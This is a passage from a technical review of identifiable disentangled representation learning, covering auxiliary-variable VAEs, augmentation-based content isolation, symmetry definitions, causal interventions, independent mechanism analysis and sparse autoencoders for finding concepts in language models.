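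In a simulation with five factors and 40 time segments, the average correlation between the iVAE's dimensions and the true factors was above 0.95. A plain VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE all failed to recover the factors. In the published paper, the researchers also claimed to prove that recovery is possible from discrete observations, but they later found an error and withdrew the proof. Their experiments still suggest that it is possible.

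### Augmented views recover the content as a block

A common way to train image encoders without labels is *data augmentation*. Software makes two altered copies of each photograph, for instance by cropping or recolouring it, and the encoder learns to give both copies similar codes. The factors that the alterations can change are called *style*, and the rest are called *content*. This resembles the earlier split into task and nuisance parts, except that the choice of alterations determines the split instead of a label.

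In their strongest theorem, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, consider an encoder g that minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

Here x and x̃ are the two versions of an image and H is the entropy of the code. An encoder that gives every image the same code would minimize the first term. The second term favors codes that spread out evenly, so the encoder has to keep some information. The only information it can keep without giving the two versions different codes is the content. *Contrastive learning* approximates this objective by pulling the codes of two versions of an image together and pushing the codes of different images apart.

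The theorem guarantees that the code is a reversible function of the content, so it holds all of the content and none of the style. But the code may not separate the factors within the content. If these include shape and size, the code may mix them in any reversible way.

The theorem assumes a smooth, reversible generator, a code of the right length, and some chance for every style factor to change. The factors need not be independent, and content may even cause style, as when an animal's species influences its colour. The proof uses Darmois's construction, previously an obstacle, to turn the content into a uniformly distributed code, which shows that an encoder can reach the best possible score. Any other encoder with that score must also ignore style.

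In a simulation with five content and five style factors, the code explained at least 98% of the variance in the content. It explained 7% of the variance in the style when all factors were independent and every style factor changed, and 80% when content influenced style. The 80% does not necessarily contradict the theorem, because content that influences style also helps to predict it. However, when the code had more dimensions than the content, it used the extra capacity to encode style.

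Von Kügelgen and colleagues then rendered images of seven kinds of object and tested what the code retained. In some runs they altered the images, as people do in practice, and in others they changed the factors and rendered the scene again. A score of 1 means a predictor could determine the factor perfectly from the code. Guessing the object's class scores about 0.14.

| How the two versions differed | Class | Spotlight position | Background hue |
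|---|---|---|---|
| Picture: colours distorted | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Scene: hues changed | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Picture: small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Scene: positions changed | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Picture: small crops and distorted colours | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

The encoder should have kept the class in every row, since neither a crop nor a colour change alters it. It did so reliably only with the rendered changes. With crops alone, it could match the two versions by background colour and ignore the object. With crops and colour distortion together, it kept the class but also the spotlight's position, which nobody had chosen as content. The choice of alterations determines what counts as content, and designers can't always foresee the result.

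### Factors defined by symmetries

These methods use changes to find the factors, but the designer still decides what counts as a factor. In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) proposed defining factors through the changes themselves. They borrowed the term *symmetry* from physics, where it means a transformation that leaves certain properties of an object unchanged. For example, rolling an apple across a table changes its position, but it is still an apple.

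Their example is an object on a grid that can move left, right, up or down and can step through a circle of colours. If it leaves the grid on one side, it comes back on the other. All the moves and colour changes form a *group*, a set of reversible transformations in which doing one after another gives a transformation that is also in the set. This group splits into three independent parts for horizontal position, vertical position and colour.

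A code is disentangled with respect to such a split if it meets two conditions. First, every transformation g of the world must have a counterpart in the code, so that

f(g · w) = g · f(w)

where f(w) is the code for the state w. Moving the object and then encoding the picture must give the same result as encoding the picture and then making the corresponding change to the code. Second, the code must divide into parts so that horizontal moves affect one part, vertical moves another and colour changes a third. Each part may use several numbers.

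Under this definition, an object's orientation has to be a single block and can't be split into separate dimensions for rotation about three axes, however good the learning method. Turning the object by 90 degrees about one axis and then another gives a different result from making the same turns in the opposite order, so the group of 3D rotations doesn't split into three independent parts.

The definition does not specify which split to use. The mixed code from the discrete version of the impossibility argument describes each position in a wrapping 32 × 32 grid by two numbers, column + row and column + 2 × row, each starting again from 0 after 31. Column 10, row 4 has the code (14, 18). Jumping from there to column 12, row 3 gives (15, 18), and jumping instead to column 9, row 5 gives (14, 19). Each jump changes only one number, so the mixed code is disentangled if these jumps count as the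 basic moves. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that groups can split in unnatural ways, and suggest that an agent could discover the natural split by acting in the world. A robot whose motors move it one column or one row at a time would have a reason to prefer columns and rows.

### Why still images are not enough

Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, built on this suggestion to argue that a learner must observe actions. Suppose an object can be red, green or blue, and an action changes its colour to the next in a fixed order. In one world the order is red, green, blue, and in another it is red, blue, green. Both worlds produce the same still images, but the action has different effects, so no code learned from still images can represent the action correctly in both. The learner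 needs *transitions*, each consisting of an image, an action and the next image.

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues tested this with a disc on a small wrap-around plane. A VAE trained on still images found the disc's horizontal and vertical positions, but its code did not show that a disc leaving on the right returns on the left. A second network, trained on transitions, learned this. They also trained a VAE with a four-number code together with a matrix for each action, which multiplied the current code to predict the next one. This model learned to represent each position as a point on a circle, so that every move became a rotation.

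The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. Still images were enough to separate the two positions in this simple world, and the transitions added information about what the actions do. In the four-number model, the researchers fixed in advance which two numbers the horizontal moves could affect, so the actions didn't reveal that division either. The theory also doesn't cover actions that can't be undone, such as eating an item, because they aren't symmetries.

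### Interventions on hidden causes

The pair theorem and the iVAE both assume some form of independence between factors. *Causal representation learning* instead aims to recover factors that influence one another and to identify which factors influence which. An *intervention* changes how one factor gets its value without changing the rules for the others.

For example, suppose a drawing program picks a shape and then a column, and usually puts hearts on the left. One intervention is to fix the column at 10. A *hard* intervention picks the column at random, regardless of the shape. A *soft* one changes the odds but still lets the shape influence the column.

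Now suppose two altered versions of the program both ignore the shape when they pick a column. One uses probabilities q(column) and the other r(column). A picture then has probability p(shape) × q(column) under one program and p(shape) × r(column) under the other. In the ratio, p(shape) cancels, leaving q(column)/r(column). A classifier trained to tell the two programs' pictures apart estimates this ratio from pixels, so its output depends only on the column, even though nobody has labelled the columns. A learner can then look for a code in which this output depends on only one dimension, and repeat the process for the other factors.

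In October 2026, Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, listed six assumptions behind the results that recover every factor separately when the generator may be any smooth, reversible function:

- Each intervention affects exactly one factor.
- It cuts that factor off from its causes.
- Interventions come in pairs, with two different ones for each factor.
- The two interventions in a pair differ enough for the ratio to vary with the factor almost everywhere.
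- The samples collected under each intervention are independent of one another.
- The learner knows how many factors there are.

Other results replace some of these assumptions with others, such as a linear generator or a known pattern of causes. Each assumption may be reasonable in some settings, but real systems seldom satisfy them all at once. For example, a robot that moves one joint usually disturbs others, and neighbouring video frames are far from independent.

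### Recovering a block when single factors are out of reach

Acartürk and colleagues replaced the first four assumptions with two conditions on the interventions as a whole. Both concern the *active block*, the set of factors that at least one intervention affects. First, any factor that causes a member of the block must also belong to it. If soft interventions on the column leave it dependent on the shape, the ratio also depends on the shape, so the shape has to be in the block. Second, the interventions together must change the data in as many different directions as the block has factors. Two interventions that each disturb both column and row can be enough if no other factor causes either one and the interventions disturb them in different ways.

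Under these conditions, a learner can recover the block without mixing in factors from outside it. The proof compares the probability of the data with and without each intervention. The logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities changes only when factors in the block change. Suppose an encoder is reversible and the log ratios depend on only as many dimensions of its code as the block has factors. Because the interventions cover every direction in the block, the block's factors don't depend on the remaining dimensions. Because the encoder is reversible, the chosen dimensions depend only on the block's factors. Those factors may still be mixed with each other, so the code may represent column and row as their sum and difference.

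Von Kügelgen and colleagues recovered the factors that stay the same, whereas this theorem recovers those that change.

The experiments used two virtual cameras to record a simulated robot arm with six joints. The first test satisfied all six usual assumptions and aimed to recover each joint separately. After fitting a scale and an offset for each joint on 1,000 samples, the researchers found typical errors of about 7 degrees for the best joint and 27 degrees for the worst. The mean squared error over the six joints was 0.105 square radians. A supervised system, RoboPEPP, had an error of 0.153 when trained with labels for 1% of the images, 0.081 with 5%, and 0.006 with all of them. Training without labels was therefore about as accurate as supervised training with a few thousand labelled poses, and much less accurate than full supervision.

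The second test used continuous videos in which the arm moved mainly one joint at a time while the others shifted slightly. These videos violated both the usual assumptions and the conditions of the new theorem. The researchers reserved six dimensions of a longer code for the joints and penalised any effect of the interventions on the other dimensions. The table shows how much of the variation in the joint angles a predictor could explain.

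| Length of code | Weight of penalty | From the six reserved dimensions | From the whole code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 50 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 100 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 32 | 50 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

The penalty moved most of the information about the joints into the reserved dimensions, though some information was lost overall. But all six joints belonged to the active block, and the camera, lighting and background never changed. The test shows that the method can gather the joints into a chosen part of the code, but it does not show whether the method can separate them from another factor that also varies. Each result also comes from a single training run.

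### Whether real data come with such information

Critics object that these theorems only replace one difficulty with another, because real data rarely come with the right pairs or interventions. This is largely true of a collection of unrelated photographs, since nobody can go back and photograph the same strangers under a different light. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement by Pairwise Similarities* (Chen and Batmanghelich, 2019) instead uses people's judgements of whether two examples are similar in a chosen factor. These judgements improved disentanglement substantially, but, as with labelling, people have to know the factor and be able to see it.

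Augmentation works on any photograph, but only for changes that software can imitate. Software can recolour a mug, for example, but a simple crop or flip can't show the mug's far side.

The objection is weaker for recordings such as videos and brain scans, because the time of each measurement is known. The iVAE paper used time in this way on scans of the hippocampus to infer which regions influence which. Two of the inferred links were anatomically impossible as direct connections, though both matched indirect ones. But time helps only if the factors' distributions change enough, which is hard to check without the true factors.

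Video also supplies pairs, but in ordinary video many factors drift a little between frames, as the joints did in the simulation of Acartürk and colleagues. The theorem assumes pairs whose shared factors match exactly. Locatello and colleagues made such pairs by choosing which factors to change in datasets where every factor was recorded. They paired even the robot-arm photographs, which are real images, in this way.

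Robots have the best prospects for recovering factors, since they can repeat an action and observe what changes, but even they may not see everything. In one simulation, a joint was hidden from a badly placed camera, so the method couldn't recover it and the researchers had to add a second camera.

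## Recovering factors from how they shape the data

Pairs, actions and interventions all give the learner something beyond the images. Some researchers hold that unlabelled images can be enough if we define factors by what they do to the data rather than by their statistics. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) give the example of hair length and gender, which are correlated but which everyone regards as different. They define two factors as distinct if each changes the data in its own way, however often they occur together.

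### How each pixel responds to each factor

The *Jacobian* of a generator is a table with a row for every pixel and a column for every factor. Each entry gives the rate at which one pixel changes as one factor increases. The entries depend on the current values of the factors, since which pixels change when a shape moves depends on where the shape is.

Suppose an image has only two pixels. One factor brightens both equally, so its column is (1, 1). Another brightens the first and darkens the second equally, so its column is (1, −1). Multiplying the columns entry by entry and adding the results gives 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, which means the columns are perpendicular, even though both factors affect both pixels. A third factor that brightens only the first pixel has the column (1, 0). The same calculation with (1, 1) gives 1, so these two effects overlap.

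Gresele and colleagues proposed in 2021 that the columns of the true generator's Jacobian, which give the direction of each factor's effect on the data, should be perpendicular at every point. They called the approach *independent mechanism analysis*. Their motivating example was several people talking in a room full of microphones. Where a speaker stands determines how that voice reaches each microphone, and the speakers presumably didn't coordinate their positions. If the directions of the factors' effects are independent and random, any two will be almost perpendicular when there are many pixels.

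They measure departures from this condition with a *contrast*:

c = Σᵢ log‖Jᵢ‖ − log|J|

Jᵢ is the column for factor i, and ‖Jᵢ‖ is its length. |J| is the volume of the box whose edges are the columns. If the edges are perpendicular, the volume equals the product of their lengths; otherwise it is smaller. The columns (1, 1) and (1, −1) have lengths that multiply to 2 and span an area of 2, so the contrast is zero. For (1, 1) and (1, 0), the product is 1.41 and the area is 1, so the contrast is about 0.35. Reordering the factors or rescaling each one separately leaves the contrast unchanged, as *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) notes.

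The contrast detects several false solutions that a test for independence alone would accept. Darmois's ranking construction always has a positive contrast if the observed numbers depend on one another. The rotation through bell curves from the impossibility theorem also has a positive contrast, provided that the true generator preserves angles and the rotation mixes in at least one factor that doesn't follow a bell curve. Gresele and colleagues generated 1,000 random two-factor mixtures, and the Darmois solution had a contrast well above zero in every one. With five and seven factors, adding the contrast as a penalty helped a model recover the factors.

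They did not prove that the condition always identifies the factors. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) made progress on *conformal* generators, which preserve angles, and also studied the wider perpendicular class. In *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis*, Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to data with more measurements than factors, such as images.

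### A ball on a field

Simon and colleagues use the position of a ball on a field to show what the perpendicular condition leaves open. We can describe the position by the distance x along the field and y across it, both measured from the centre. We can also use the distance r from the centre and the angle θ, with x = r cos θ and y = r sin θ. If the data are the coordinates x and y themselves, the columns are:

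| Factor | Column | At x = 4, y = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| x | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| y | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| r | (cos θ, sin θ) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| θ | (−r sin θ, r cos θ) | (−3, 4) |

The first two are perpendicular. For the other two, the sum is −r cos θ sin θ + r sin θ cos θ = 0, or −2.4 + 2.4 at the point in the table. Because both descriptions satisfy the condition everywhere except at the centre, where the angle has no effect, the condition doesn't distinguish between them.

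Testing whether the columns are perpendicular can distinguish the Cartesian description from the polar one if the picture responds more strongly in one direction. Suppose a low camera makes a metre along the field change the picture twice as much as a metre across it. The columns for x and y become (2, 0) and (0, 1), which are still perpendicular. At x = 4, y = 3, the columns for r and θ become (1.6, 0.6) and (−6, 4). Their dot product is −7.2, so they are not perpendicular and the polar description fails the test.

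When both descriptions pass, we can choose between them by looking at where the ball can go. On a field 100 metres long and 60 wide, every x from −50 to 50 can occur with every y from −30 to 30. But some distances can occur only at certain angles. The ball can be 40 metres from the centre towards a goal, but 40 metres towards the side would put it off the field. If we require every combination of values to be possible, we must choose x and y.

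Suppose instead that the ball stays on the bend of a running track, in a quarter ring between 37 and 46 metres from the bend's centre. Every distance can occur with every angle. The coordinates x = 5 and y = 5 are each possible, but together they give a point on the grass inside the bend. The same requirement, that every value of one factor can occur with every value of the other, therefore selects distance and angle here.

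On a full disc, neither x and y nor radius and angle are clearly the better factors, because some combinations of x and y fall outside the disc and all angles meet at its centre. Simon and colleagues also studied conformal generators whose factors fill a known region of some other shape. In three or more dimensions, most bounded regions without holes determine the code up to the region's own symmetries, such as turning a cube by 90 degrees. A disc still allows many codes, and a crescent allowed two in their experiments.

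Only the outline of the region matters here, so the ball may spend most of its time in one corner. Independence depends instead on how often the ball is at each position, and it may not be enough to determine which coordinates are the factors. If the ball's positions follow a bell curve with equal spread in every direction, x and y are independent, but so are r and θ. Gresele and colleagues point out that the contrast can't identify the factors in that case.

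### The assumptions of the 2026 theorems

The two theorems of Simon and colleagues share these assumptions about the generator and the factors:

- The generator is reversible, adds no noise and is *real-analytic*, which means so smooth that its behaviour in one small region determines it everywhere.
- The range of the factors has no holes.
- The generator stays well behaved at the extremes. When one factor reaches the end of its range, the others still have distinct effects.
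- Different factors change the data in perpendicular directions at every point.
- There is no purely joint variation. Take any two permitted generators that produce the same images, and consider the rotation between their sets of perpendicular directions. If this rotation doesn't change at all, to any order, when we vary each factor alone, it must not change when we vary several together.

The first theorem also assumes that the factors are independent and that at most one follows a bell curve. The second doesn't assume independence, but requires that the factors have a bounded range and, as Roth and colleagues assumed, that every combination of their values is possible. In both cases, unlimited unlabelled data determine every factor, up to order and rescaling.

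The proof of the second theorem compares two codes that fit the same images. After rescaling, each code fills a cube, and converting one code into the other maps the cube onto itself. Because this map is smooth and reversible, it takes corners to corners and edges to edges, so the axes of the two codes must line up along every edge. The assumption about joint variation then extends this alignment to the interior.

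That last assumption is easy to overlook, but the result depends on it. For example, the rectangular field could have a bent grid instead of a straight one. The two goal lines stay straight, but the lines across the field between them bulge towards one goal in the middle and meet both sidelines at right angles. A second family of lines runs from goal line to goal line and crosses the first at right angles everywhere. This grid gives every spot two numbers, allows every combination of them and satisfies the perpendicular condition, but its numbers are not x and y. It matches the straight grid along the edges and differs only inside, which is the kind of difference that the last assumption rules out.

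Formally, the assumption only prevents a class of generators from including both grids, without determining which to keep. Simon and colleagues argue that it amounts to a condition on each generator individually, because a purely joint effect would be a mechanism that belongs to no factor. Read this way, the assumption favours the straight grid. Under either reading, perpendicular effects and complete combinations are not sufficient by themselves.

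### Tests on artificial data

Simon and colleagues tested the theorems with *normalizing flows*, networks that run exactly in both directions and can therefore compute the probability of each data point. They generated data from three, six or nine factors, either independent or strongly dependent, using generators that satisfied the perpendicular condition. Half the generators were conformal and half were more general. They trained flows with and without the contrast as a penalty, 30 times in each setting, for a total of 720 models.

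All the models fitted the data about equally well. The plain flows consistently failed to recover the factors, while the penalised flows often recovered them almost perfectly. The penalised flows did about as well with dependent factors as with independent ones. The experiment with six independent factors also included VAEs. In both columns of the table, a score of 1 is perfect. The separation score measures the degree to which each dimension encodes only one factor.

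| Model | Correlation with the true factors | Separation score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain flow | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| Flow with the penalty | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| VAE | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.89 | 0.68 |

The penalty enforced perpendicular effects but not the assumption about joint variation. The objective therefore allowed solutions like the bent grid, though training apparently rarely produced them.

Recovery got worse with nine factors. Some models folded their code over on itself, so they fit the data well but recovered the wrong factors. An extra penalty that kept points near the boundary in place reduced this problem, but it required some knowledge of the region's shape. The method also computes the whole Jacobian at every training step, which takes too much computation for images. The researchers built the generators to satisfy the condition, so the experiments show that the method can work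 when the condition holds, but they provide no evidence about photographs.

### Why independent noise favours perpendicular effects

In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) found that training a VAE implicitly penalizes its decoder's Jacobian. The model adds separate noise to each dimension of the code. If a dimension has noise σ and its column in the Jacobian has length ℓ, the noise adds about σ²ℓ² to the squared error. Reducing the noise raises the VAE's KL penalty, and for a given KL penalty the product of the noise levels is roughly fixed. With two dimensions and a product of 1, the smallest possible added error is 2ℓ₁ℓ₂.

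Their example is a decoder with three outputs and the columns (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1). The columns have lengths √50 and √3, so the damage is at least 2√150, or 24.5. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees and the decoder undoes the rotation, the outputs without noise are exactly the same, but the new columns have lengths √30.5 and √22.5, and the minimum damage rises to 52.4. Rotation never changes the area that the columns span, and for a given area the product of the lengths is smallest when the columns are perpendicular. For this decoder, perpendicular columns would lower the minimum damage to 23.2. The VAE and the contrast therefore both compare the product of the column lengths with the volume the columns span, which is an area when there are two columns.

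The argument assumes that the model either uses each dimension precisely or ignores it, which was close to true for more than 90% of training in every test. It also predicts that the preference will vanish if the noise in different dimensions is allowed to be correlated, because the model can then rotate the noise along with the code. Rolínek and colleagues trained a model that allows correlated noise as a control.

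| Model on dSprites | Distance from perpendicular | Separation score |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| VAE | 1.08 | 0.21 |
| Plain autoencoder | 1.62 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE with correlated noise | 1.73 | 0.12 |

A random decoder has a distance of 1.86, so the control had almost no preference left.

Reizinger and colleagues developed the theory further in 2022, as did Allen in 2024. Simon and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which they changed only the noise of a β-VAE, replacing its independent distribution with a more flexible one. This should help the code match its independent prior, so the scores should have risen if independence separates the factors. Instead, the average separation score over ten runs fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D. The β-VAE's scores on Shapes3D varied widely between runs, but four other scores also fell on both datasets.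 Plain flows also suggest that independence isn't enough to separate the factors, since their training rewards independent dimensions and they still mix the factors.

This explains some of the success of VAEs and why it was only partial. The preference for one rotation exists only if the factors change the image by different amounts. When a round spot moves, a step sideways and a step up change the image equally, so the noise does not favor column and row over the two diagonals, which are also perpendicular. When the amounts differ, the model tends towards the directions in which the image varies most, as principal component analysis does, and these need not be the factors people had in mind.

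### Entropy-ordered flows

*From Core to Detail* applied the explicit penalty to photographs. To reduce computation, its *entropy-ordered flows* check one randomly chosen column per image at each step, so training takes about 2.5 times as long as for a plain flow. The main experiment used celebrity photographs of 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, so each image has 2,352 numbers and its code has as many dimensions.

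The researchers tested whether separate training runs find the same features. They matched the dimensions of two models and counted a dimension as stable if both versions changed the image in similar enough directions. About 121 dimensions were stable after 300 passes through the data, and about 154 after 500. The best VAE had 16 stable dimensions out of 32, and plain flows had none. Some features affected the whole picture, such as head pose, while others were local, such as eye direction. The most local feature changed about 3% of the pixels. When the researchers shuffled the pixels of every photograph in the same way, the flow found the same features, so it had not relied on information about which pixels are neighbours.

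Stability alone is weak evidence that these are the true factors. Ordinary principal component analysis had about 650 stable components because its solution is unique. On datasets with known factors, the flows did no better overall than VAEs. Their best separation score on dSprites was 0.19, compared with 0.25 for β-TCVAE. On Shapes3D it was 0.52, compared with 0.42 for β-TCVAE.

*From Core to Detail* also conjectures, without proof, that perpendicular generators with independent factors can't represent every distribution, however large the network. The conditions might be restrictive because their number grows faster than the number of coordinates we can choose. With d factors we can choose d coordinates, but d(d − 1)/2 pairs of them must be perpendicular, which means three pairs for three factors and 45 for ten. Training therefore encourages the flows to meet the condition but doesn't require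 it, allowing some overlap if that improves the fit.

### Does this overturn the impossibility result?

The theorem of Locatello and colleagues, which is about arbitrary generators, still holds, although Simon and colleagues write that their findings "challenge the prevailing impossibility claims". The mixing step in Locatello and colleagues' construction generally destroys the perpendicular effects, so the new theorems exclude such generators by assumption. The perpendicular condition is an inductive bias of the kind that Locatello and colleagues had called for. Its novelty is that it is precise, doesn't require independent factors and, with the other assumptions, leads to a proof.

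The theorem does not show that the bias matches real data. Simon and colleagues describe the condition as a definition of a meaningful factor, not as an empirical property to check in a dataset. This protects the theorem from counterexamples but does not guarantee that the recovered factors are the ones people want, such as shape and lighting. For example, making a mug larger and moving it closer to the camera change nearly the same pixels in nearly the same way. Size and distance therefore fail the definition, though a robot reaching for the mug needs to know both.

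If the true factors are unknown, we can only test the condition indirectly, by checking whether the penalty makes the model fit new data worse. For the celebrity photographs, a moderate penalty gave the best fit to unseen images and a much stronger one fit them worse, but the researchers suspect that noise in their estimate of the penalty caused the decline. The value of this test depends on the conjecture, because if perpendicular generators could represent any distribution, we would learn nothing about the real generator from a good fit. This can happen when the factors are dependent, since a generator that copies its factors straight into the data is perpendicular and fits any distribution of the same dimension.

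The units of measurement also matter. If a camera doubles the response of the first pixel in the two-pixel image, the columns (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are no longer perpendicular. The factors are the same, but they now fail the test because of how the camera records them.

When the factors are known, we can test the assumptions directly by drawing an image, changing one factor slightly, subtracting the two pictures, and repeating this for another factor. The two difference images approximate two columns of the Jacobian. Even dSprites doesn't pass this test exactly. A long, thin ellipse that leans like a forward slash looks almost the same after a small move to the right as after a small move down, so the effects of horizontal and vertical position overlap heavily. Simon and colleagues suggest that VAEs often succeed on synthetic images because such images satisfy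 the assumptions, but tilted ellipses can satisfy them only approximately, if at all.

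## Finding factors inside networks that are already trained

All the methods so far train a new model to separate the factors. But large networks have already been trained for other tasks, such as predicting the next word of a text, and a network that does this well presumably has to keep track of tense, topic and tone. Many researchers therefore think that such networks already represent the factors, and that the task is to read them out of the networks' *activations*, the lists of numbers that their layers compute for each word. Researchers in this area usually call a factor that people can name, such as past tense, a *concept*.

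*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) supports this view with artificial sequences whose hidden state has several parts. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned to represent each part separately as they learned to predict the next symbol, even when they had enough room to represent every combination of the parts.

### Several concepts in one neuron

Most neurons in a trained network don't correspond to a single concept, although they are the obvious place to look for one. Some neurons in vision models, for example, respond to both poetry and dice. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 explain the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. GPT-4's short explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 neurons, or under 2%.

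One explanation is *superposition*, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network in superposition represents more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept a direction that involves several neurons. For example, two neurons can hold three concepts if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

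The first neuron responds to all three concepts. To read a concept, we multiply the activations by its direction entry by entry and add the results. If only A is present, we get 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others, so ignoring negative values gives the right answer. If A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and we read 0.5 for each instead of 1. If all three are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0), and we read 0 for every concept. Superposition therefore works well only if concepts are *sparse*, meaning that few are present at once.

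### Sparse autoencoders and probes

A *sparse autoencoder* tries to undo superposition by rewriting the activations h as a much longer code z:

z = σ(Wh + b), ĥ = Dz + b′

The function σ sets most entries of the code to zero. W and D are tables of weights, and b and b′ are constants. Each entry of z is a *feature*, and the matching column of D is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction ĥ. A common version minimises

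‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ|zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes every active feature. Another version, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries. For instance, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, turned 768 activations of a small language model into codes of 4,096 features, with 40 active at a time.

The penalty on active features also favours some directions over others. If a single concept is present with strength 1, a code with an axis along its direction has a penalty of 1. A code whose two axes are rotated by 45 degrees needs 0.71 on each, so its penalty is 1.41. This bias is close to Thurstone's preference for loadings with many zeros, and it depends on a similar assumption, that most concepts are absent most of the time.

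A supervised probe can find only concepts that someone has chosen and labelled. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels and may find concepts nobody thought of, but someone then has to work out what each of its thousands of features responds to.

### Sentences with four known concepts

Nobody has a full list of the concepts in ordinary text, so it is hard to check what a sparse autoencoder has found. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by generating sentences from a grammar that recorded four concepts for each one: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They generated 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. They could correlate two concepts to a chosen degree, for example by including more science sentences with positive sentiment.

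They ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B, without changing either model. They then trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations. One kind learned from the differences between pairs of sentences in which some concepts had changed, much as earlier methods learned from pairs of images. For comparison, they trained a probe for every value of every concept and tested public autoencoders trained on large collections of ordinary text.

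The probes tracked the concepts best, usually by a wide margin, until the correlation between concepts in the training data reached about 0.9. Mueller and colleagues conclude that anyone who already knows which concepts to look for should use supervised methods. The autoencoder trained on differences was among the best unsupervised methods, and correlation between concepts did not make it worse. The public autoencoders did about as well as the best ones trained on the generated sentences.

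By the usual disentanglement scores, most features followed only one concept. But a predictor generally needed about ten features to reach its best performance at detecting a concept. Researchers call this division of one concept among several features *feature splitting*. Past tense, for example, might have separate features for "was", verbs ending in "-ed", and other forms.

The researchers tested whether the features control the concepts by *steering* the models, which means changing a feature while the network runs. For each concept value, they took the feature that tracked it best and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. They decoded the result, added back what the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, and let the network continue. They then used probes on the last layer to measure how much the evidence for each concept changed.

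Steering usually moved the intended concept in the right direction, but it often moved other concepts too. The table shows selectivity, which is the size of the intended change divided by the sum of the changes in all values of the other concepts.

| Autoencoder | Pythia, weak correlation | Pythia, strong | Gemma, weak | Gemma, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (charge for active features) | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
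| TopK | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Trained on differences | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

At a selectivity of 0.29, the side effects add up to about 3.4 times the intended change. That sum covers seven to nine values, so the intended change may still be larger than any single side effect. Some features were much more selective than average, and the best scored 1.29. Stronger correlation in the training data didn't consistently lower selectivity, so correlated data can't be the main cause of the side effects.

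The researchers then steered two features at once and compared the result with the sum of the two separate effects. The sum explained at least 98% of the variation in every setting. The features therefore hardly interacted, even though each one changed several concepts.

### Detecting a concept and changing it

These results are compatible because an autoencoder's encoder determines when a feature is active, while its decoder determines what the feature adds to the activations. Suppose later layers read positive sentiment from one number and scientific topic from another. A feature that is active only in positive sentences might add (1, 0.5), and a feature that is active only in scientific sentences might add (0.3, 1). Each feature tracks one concept perfectly, but turning up either feature changes both numbers. Turning up both features adds (1.3, 1.5), exactly the sum of their separate effects.

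Even if feature splitting produces ten features that each respond only to past tense, the directions they add can still affect sentiment. The decoder is trained to reconstruct the activations, and a direction can help with that even if it affects more than one concept later in the network. Mueller and colleagues had expected that if steering failed, it would be because it changed the target concept too little. They cite earlier evidence that the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly different from those that control it in the output.

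The experiment used simple sentences and only four concepts, each with a few fixed values. The steering also pushed features beyond their normal range, which may have added to the side effects. But removing a feature, which keeps it within that range, also has inconsistent effects. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual features from Gemma-2-2B, each in many contexts, and recorded how the model's scores for possible next words changed. For most features, the changes did not point in one consistent direction.

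A feature can have a clear meaning and a real influence on the output without being a reliable control, partly because some features seem to support an operation instead of standing for a fixed piece of information. For example, if a feature helps the model copy a word from earlier in the text, removing the feature lowers the score of whichever word the model was about to copy. The effects of such features were mostly scattered. Features involved in recalling a city's country had more orderly effects, but even these effects usually varied in several directions.

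### Whether repeated training finds the same features

If features are the factors a network uses, training a second autoencoder on the same activations should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. Only 30% of the features were shared between seeds for an autoencoder with about 131,000 features, trained on activations from part of the language model Llama 3 8B. They concluded that the features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

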